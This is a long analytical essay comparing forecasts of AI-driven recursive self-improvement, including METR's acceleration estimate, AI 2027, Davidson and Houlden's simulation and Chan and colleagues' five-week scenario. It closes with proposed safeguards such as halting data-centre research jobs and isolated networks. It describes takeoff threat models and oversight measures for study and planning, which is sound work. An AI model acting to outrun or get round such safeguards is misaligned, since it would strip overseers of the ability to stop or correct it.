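METR regarded the October polls, which staff answered casually on the messaging service Slack, as very weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys, citing METR's research on how badly people judge these gains. Even if every answer were accurate, someone who works 12 times as fast on some tasks may still spend much of the day waiting for an experiment to finish.

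METR's estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. That also helps explain why outsiders saw no acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Epoch's line also follows the best models from any company, so one company can speed up for a while without changing its slope.

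There are good reasons for caution about the 1.9. METR itself warned that the index consists of easily checked tasks, where AI progress may be unusually fast, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is "hard to say exactly how much".

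*Iron Makes Iron*, a November essay by an OpenAI employee, describes a further objection from sceptics, that Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR was confident that *training* runs had not been growing faster than before. But companies also use computing power for experiments and to run their agents, and a rapid increase in those uses could account for part of what looks like the work of better AI.

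Since training compute is ruled out as a cause of the speedup, software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists estimates that the industry's software efficiency triples each year and its training compute grows four- to fivefold. If Anthropic's progress used to come from the same mix, and the two count equally, then progressing 1.9 times as fast overall requires software to improve about three times as fast as before. Software efficiency would then double every two and a half months instead of every seven or eight. The first doubling in the reference story would still be more than 100 times faster than that.

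### How strong the loop is

If better coding agents double the speed of research once, progress may continue at twice the old speed without accelerating further.

Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors estimate the strength of the feedback loop in the same paper. They calculate that gaining one point on the Epoch index requires about 15 percent more software efficiency at the same training compute. They assume a returns parameter of 1, since software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Under that assumption, progress continues at the same pace if research effort grows by 15 percent per point. So if each point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive, the loop can sustain an acceleration without extra people or chips.

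An estimate based on engineers' reports of their own productivity puts the actual gain at around 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. At 14 points a year, that makes research a little more than three times as productive each year. Reaching the threshold would require a factor of about seven.

This result depends heavily on the returns parameter. The paper lists one estimate of software progress as high as tenfold a year. With the same growth in research effort, the returns parameter would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. Another estimate, a 2.5-fold yearly gain, would raise the threshold to about 18 percent. The 9 percent figure comes from self-reports, which METR distrusts.

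Two of the co-authors also call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft in a research note for METR (2026). They don't consider the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper itself finds that the feedback is getting stronger.

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. In September 2026 he estimated that it would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the paper's figures imply a factor of about 1.7. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his argument that AI can automate only short stretches of research, that each gain in ability brings less of a speed-up, and that further progress requires exponentially more money and computing power. The economists Luis Garicano and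 Alex Imas also find that every unit of progress has cost more than the last.

Naam also argued that nobody could yet see AI progress accelerating. METR's findings have since weakened this argument considerably, at least for Anthropic. They don't refute his points about diminishing returns, because progress can get faster and more expensive at the same time. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but according to Infobae, METR had no confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

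### What a first step would look like

By the paper's figures, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. If "ten times as intelligent" means ten times the effective compute, the AI in the reference story gains about 15 points by day 2 and 45 by day 5. At 14 points a year, the first gain would take about a year and the second more than three years.

Such a jump would be noticeable without careful statistical analysis, provided the tests were hard enough to register it and the company ran them in time. The earlier signs are less obvious. *From Grind to Grasp*, a paper from October 2026, offers a useful standard for recognising them. A system must help to produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, and such gains must continue from one system to the next. A company that gets faster results by doubling its number of chips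 doesn't meet this standard.

A laboratory could check for the first step of a cascade by recording how much human labour and computing power went into each new model and how many points the model gained. In a cascade, each point would take less labour and computing power from one model to the next, even though later points are harder to gain. People would also no longer need to intervene, because an AI that needs a researcher's help with most of the half-day tasks it completes successfully can't finish a round of improvement overnight.

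The time between models would also have to shrink. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October, so one finished training roughly every month or two. Each may have taken longer than that to develop, because a company can start work on the next model before the last one is finished. For the reference story to begin, an AI would have to design, train and test a better successor within hours or a few days, and that successor would have to do the same.

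Outsiders see little of this while the models remain unreleased. They can watch the price of renting AI chips. Todd suggests this price should rise if algorithms improve rapidly while the supply of chips lags behind, because each chip can then do more valuable work. But a rush of new customers would also raise the price, and because the price moves over weeks, it would be a late sign of a takeoff that lasts five days.

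## How forecasters turn the story into dates and probabilities

Anyone watching for the first step of a cascade has to decide how soon to expect it and how likely it is. A cascade story describes one path without giving its probability. A forecaster names milestones that other people could recognise, estimates a range for the time between each one and the next, and publishes the forecast before anyone knows the outcome.

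That makes it possible to score the forecast afterwards. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Someone who gave 60 percent to an event that never happened scores 0.36, and someone who gave it 90 percent scores a worse 0.81. Urban's "could happen" can't be scored. To turn the reference story into a forecast, its teller would have to choose a test for human level and something to measure, then state the chance that this measure will rise a thousandfold within five days of an AI passing the test.

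### AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is both a story and a set of forecasts. The story follows a fictional AI company month by month. Behind it are several technical supplements, and Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, cover the passage to superintelligence. They assume that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story, and estimate how long three further milestones would take:

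- A *superhuman coder* does the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast. On 5 percent of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* does the same for the whole research job, including the choice of experiments.
- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is further ahead again. Its lead over the superhuman researcher, counted in doublings of skill, is twice the lead of the company's best researcher over its median one.
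- *Artificial superintelligence* has a lead of that kind over the best human professionals in every cognitive task.

For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland first guess how long people would need to cross it without AI help and with a fixed stock of chips. They then guess how much AI speeds up the work. A speed-up of 5 means one week with AI produces as much software progress as five weeks without it.

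| Milestone | Median date (80% interval) | Date in the story | Speed-up | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
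| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

Kokotajlo and Lifland think the superhuman coder would make coding itself about 100 times as fast. The estimated overall speed-up is only 5 because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. The estimate of 25 is based mostly on surveys in which AI researchers answered questions about hypothetical scenarios.

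They build a range for the first gap by assigning probabilities to four cases. They give a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or very nearly, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. They give a 25 percent chance that it only needs new training exercises that use no more computing power than before, which would take people about two years. They give a 30 percent chance that the exercises need much more computing power, and a 30 percent chance that the problem is scientific rather than engineering. Either of these last two cases would take about five years, with a range of 2 to 15.

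A simplified calculation shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose people alone would need *H* years to cross a gap, and the speed-up climbs by a steady percentage from *m₀* at its start to *m₁* at its end. The crossing then takes

(*H* / *m₀*) · (1 − *m₀*/*m₁*) / ln(*m₁*/*m₀*) years.

With the central values, the three gaps take 4.8, 3.6 and 1.9 months, so 118 years of human research is done in about ten months. The full simulation, which draws the human-only times from wide ranges, gives a median of 13 months.

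Those ranges are very wide. For the last gap, the 80 percent interval runs from 2.4 to a million years of human work. This is why superintelligence might arrive three months after the superhuman coder or not until after 2100. It also explains how the story can be faster than the forecast behind it. The story reaches superintelligence in December 2027, four months before the forecast's median date.

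AI 2027 goes as far as the reference story in one respect. If "a thousand times as intelligent" refers to research output, a 2,000-fold speed-up is more than enough. At that pace, a year of progress takes under four and a half hours. But the AI in AI 2027 needs about a year to get there, rather than days.

The forecasters have revised their work several times. According to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement on when the superhuman coder arrives, changes Eli Lifland made in May 2025 after feedback moved his dates later "noticeably but not greatly". In December, AI Futures (2025) announced a new model covering both the arrival date and the takeoff. It puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because its makers now expect less help from AI before that point.

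Early in 2026 they also graded their predictions for 2025. The quantities they had forecast were advancing at about two-thirds of the predicted pace. At that pace, the superhuman coder, which they had predicted for 23 months after publication, would arrive in about early 2028.

That is a respectable result for a forecast that many people thought absurdly fast. But it covers only the period before the superhuman coder, and progress could run late up to that point and still be very fast in the year after. The takeoff forecast also depends on a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. If that month passes without one, nobody can score the takeoff dates as published, and the predicted speed-ups can't be tested until one exists.

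### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, skip the milestones. They begin with AI that can replace every researcher at an AI company and ask how much progress follows on a fixed stock of chips. Their answer depends on three uncertain inputs:

- the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves once this AI goes to work;
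- the returns parameter, which determines whether progress then speeds up further or slows down;
- the distance to the limits of software, which determines how long improvement can continue.

They draw a value for each input at random from a range they consider plausible, run the growth model, and repeat this many times. The share of runs with a given outcome is their probability for it. They put about 60 percent on more than three years of AI progress being compressed into less than one year, and about 20 percent on more than ten years. A "year" of progress means the amount made in a year at the recent pace. Better software and more computing power together produced that pace, but in the simulation software has to supply all of the progress.

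They expect an explosion by the definition used here, but probably a limited one. Fitting three years of progress into one year requires progress to be only a little more than three times as fast on average.

The third input is the shakiest. One author explained on LessWrong that he had interviewed people about how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain, then asked others to review the guesses. When a reader objected that the range was too narrow, he accepted the criticism. A wider range would put more probability on "really dramatic intelligence explosions" by letting the explosion run further. But it would not shorten the first doubling, which has to be fast for the reference story to happen.

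### Five weeks for a year's progress

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) contains the most prominent forecast of 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth are also authors, so the paper isn't a fully independent check on the earlier forecasts.

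Two of Chan and colleagues' numbers attracted attention. The first is that a single company could soon run the equivalent of "at least millions" of top human researchers. In the supplement, they estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. They divide this by about 500,000, the number of tokens models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a test of AI research skills, which they treat as one researcher's working day. The result is 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the tokens per day of work are off by a factor of ten either way.

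This assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. It also assumes that the company would use all its capacity for running models this way, leaving none for its customers.

The second number is the five weeks. Chan and colleagues use the growth model, with the research labour proportional to software efficiency, A. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^0.39, and the rest follows:

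1. Each doubling of A makes progress 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long.
2. To become ten times as fast, progress needs about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for today's software.
4. The nine doublings together take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

After roughly a year and a half, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

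The calculation leaves out the millions of new researchers. It assumes that progress is still at today's pace on the day AI takes over all the research, which probably makes the start too slow. Chan and colleagues also leave out shortages of computing power and data, which makes later progress too fast if those shortages matter.

The λ of 1.40 is also implausibly high. If λ is 1 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, progress takes 23 months to reach the tenfold pace. Across the cited central estimates of *r*, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, it takes between 14 months and three years. The uncertainty ranges for two of the three fields extend below 1, and if *r* is below 1, progress never reaches that pace.

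Chan and colleagues state the main conditions next to the number: full automation, returns that stay this high, and no other bottlenecks. News coverage left out some of these. In the Axios article *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) reported the number as "one scenario" and added that Chan and colleagues consider an explosion far from certain. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn put the five weeks in a headline without any conditions, although Dong Jing's article underneath gives the year and a half and the assumption about returns.

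### How far the models are from five days

The three forecasts measure different things, so the table below compares each with the reference story using that forecast's own measure. The last column is calculated from the published inputs and is not a claim by the forecasters.

| Forecast | What happens | Time it takes | What five days would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | 13 months (median) | An average speed-up of about 8,600 |
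| Davidson and Houlden | More than three years of progress | Less than a year (about 60% likely) | An average speed-up of at least 220 |
| Chan and colleagues | A thousandfold gain in software efficiency | About 18 months | A first doubling in 30 hours, not 4.5 months |

Eth and Davidson likewise think that if a software intelligence explosion occurs, the first AI that can fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better AI "within months". All of these takeoffs are fast by ordinary standards, but the median durations are about a hundred times as long as the takeoff in the reference story.

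Higher returns wouldn't bring the timeline down to five days, because the first doubling alone takes 4.5 months in Chan and colleagues' model. The pace on day 0 would have to be more than a hundred times today's. Davidson and Houlden's model includes this initial speed-up as an input, and anyone predicting five days would need to justify a very high value for it.

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's model, takeoff could also be fast because the gaps themselves are small. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher already exists, and people would need only 2.3 years to cross the next gap and 2.4 years to cross the last. These are the low ends of the two 80 percent intervals, so the forecasters give each gap a one-in-ten chance of being that small or smaller. By the simplified formula, superintelligence would then arrive in about two weeks. Takeoffs of a few weeks are therefore unlikely but possible in this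 model, and they result from small gaps rather than high returns.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys show whether people other than the few who model takeoff find such results believable. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked the same questions of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. One question asks how likely this argument is to be "broadly correct": if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" over "less than 5 years".

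In 2023, 53 percent of respondents gave it at least an even chance, but only 9 percent chose "quite likely" (above 80 percent). Another 20 percent chose "likely", and 24 percent chose "about even chance". The rest were split almost equally between "unlikely" and "quite unlikely".

Other questions cover what happens after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that global technological improvement would "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" within two years of that point, and an 80 percent chance within thirty. For machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", the medians were 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty.

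The shortest period in these questions is two years, so the surveys don't directly cover an explosion within days. But a respondent who gives a 10 percent chance to an explosion in the first two years can't consistently give more than 10 percent to one in the first five days. The questions also count from the point when machines beat people at *every* task. By then, machines would have been doing AI research for a long time, and part of the explosion might already be over.

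*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI goes from helping with code to working as an autonomous developer, but their predictions diverged after that. Researchers at the leading AI companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did.

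Both groups may have reasons to lean the way they do. People inside the companies see unreleased models and internal data, but they also chose to work there, often because they expect a great deal from AI. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to talk, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations, so the sample can't settle the matter. Field and colleagues described the idea to them as AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time" but gave no duration, so two people who accepted it could have had takeoffs of very different lengths in mind.

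### Forecasts of slower change

Nathan Lambert wrote his April 2025 essay for Interconnects as a reply to AI 2027, whose predicted speed-ups in AI research he called very unlikely. He argued that research could speed up that much only if the obstacles were writing code and using chips efficiently. In his experience the work is messier, and researchers look through data, develop intuitions and sometimes risk a large training run on a hunch. While building a family of open models called Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of examples about following instructions also improved the models' mathematics. He considers this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by trying to raise a score.

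He also distrusts the steep rise in AI test scores. Companies treat a new test as a training goal and may pay millions of dollars for practice data that looks almost identical to it. Scores then shoot up without a matching rise in general ability. He expected a great deal of AI progress but no obvious acceleration.

METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast counts against the last part of that forecast, but not much against the rest, because a factor of two is far below 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly agree with Lambert, since they estimate that a hundredfold gain in coding would yield a fivefold gain overall. Their main disagreement with him starts at the next milestone, where AI is supposed to have the intuitions as well. Lambert thinks that training on narrow scores won't produce them. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30 percent chance that this is a deep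 scientific problem, and even then they expect people to solve it within years.

Other sceptics expect a takeoff that lasts for decades. In their view, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, shortages of computing power slow AI research, while regulation and the time it takes to build factories slow the use of AI in the economy, including in chip factories. AI gets a little better, automates a little more, and the cycle repeats. AI 2027's forecasters reply to the first point that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently, and that about half of AI's scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms. But the supply of chips was also growing in those years. The second point is a good reason to expect slow effects on the economy, but a much weaker reason to expect a slow takeoff inside a data centre.

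Some observers doubt that a self-improvement loop has begun. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some people see today's AI-assisted research as the first stage of Good's intelligence explosion, while others see the AI involved as an ordinary tool, like spreadsheets or modern programming languages.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a slower but still dramatic forecast. They expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even with no software feedback loop, no further growth in computing power and slower gains in efficiency. Even an AI that stopped improving would be enough, because there would be so many copies of it.

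### Does the equation decide the answer?

A forecaster who feeds modest data into an equation that can reach infinity will get an explosion out of it. Ord makes a careful version of this complaint. The usual models let the pace of progress depend on a *power* of A, which makes growth that is faster than exponential but always finite look like a rare exception. Ord points out that this conclusion comes mostly from the assumed form of the equation.

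It's easy to test how much this matters. Take Chan and colleagues' model, in which the growth rate is proportional to A^0.39, and replace that factor with 1 + 0.39 ln A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, as Ord notes, preferred a similar form because it never reaches infinity. The two versions respond almost identically to small gains. If both start with a doubling of 4.5 months, they give these times:

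| | Power of A | Logarithm of A |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 3.6 months |
| Thousandfold gain | 18 months | 25 months |
| Tenfold pace | 17 months | 43 months |
| Infinite A | 19 months | Never |

After two doublings, no realistic measurement could tell the two apart, yet one reaches the tenfold pace in a year and a half, while the other takes more than three and a half years. So the objection is right about the famous five-week figure, which depends on the shape of a curve far beyond the data. Nobody has evidence for that shape.

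The modellers have a reasonable reply, which Ord also sets out. They claim only that the curve might fit a substantial part of the path better than an equally simple alternative, and might explain why progress is speeding up. Hardly any of them think that A will become infinite. Exponential growth is likewise a useful model of a young population, even though no population grows forever. Chan and colleagues warn that the equation may not hold for extremely large amounts of research.

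The reply works best for the first few doublings, where the two versions agree and the forecast can soon be compared with events. AI 2027's forecasters avoid a single equation but rely on guesses instead, though someone who distrusts their answer can at least see which guess to change. Since December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast has included a note that it depends substantially on intuitive judgment because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

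The choice of equation hardly matters for the five-day story. Both versions in the table take well over a year, because both begin with a doubling that takes four and a half months.

### Planning for the extreme case

A planner can use the reference story without believing it. Engineers test a dam against a far larger flood than they expect, to see what fails first. Similarly, a government or an AI company can check which parts of its plan for an intelligence explosion would still work if it had only five days.

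Chan and colleagues want governments to write emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress and rehearse them in war games. They also suggest limits on how fast AI abilities may increase, ways to halt particular research jobs in a data centre, and isolated networks for the riskiest systems. Most of these could work within days if set up beforehand. A rule that stops automated research once a measured ability rises too fast would work in a five-day takeoff as well as a ten-month one, but a plan that begins with a three-week safety evaluation or a search for the person with authority to stop the research would work only in the slower one.

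MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave the planning for these problems to better AI in the future. A takeoff of five days would allow no time to hand it over later.

Planners shouldn't base the whole plan on the extreme case, though. Safeguards fast enough for a five-day takeoff have to act almost automatically, so they will sometimes stop harmless work. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could misuse such powers to hold back every company except a favoured one. A takeoff of a year or more would leave time for a person to check an alarm before stopping work.
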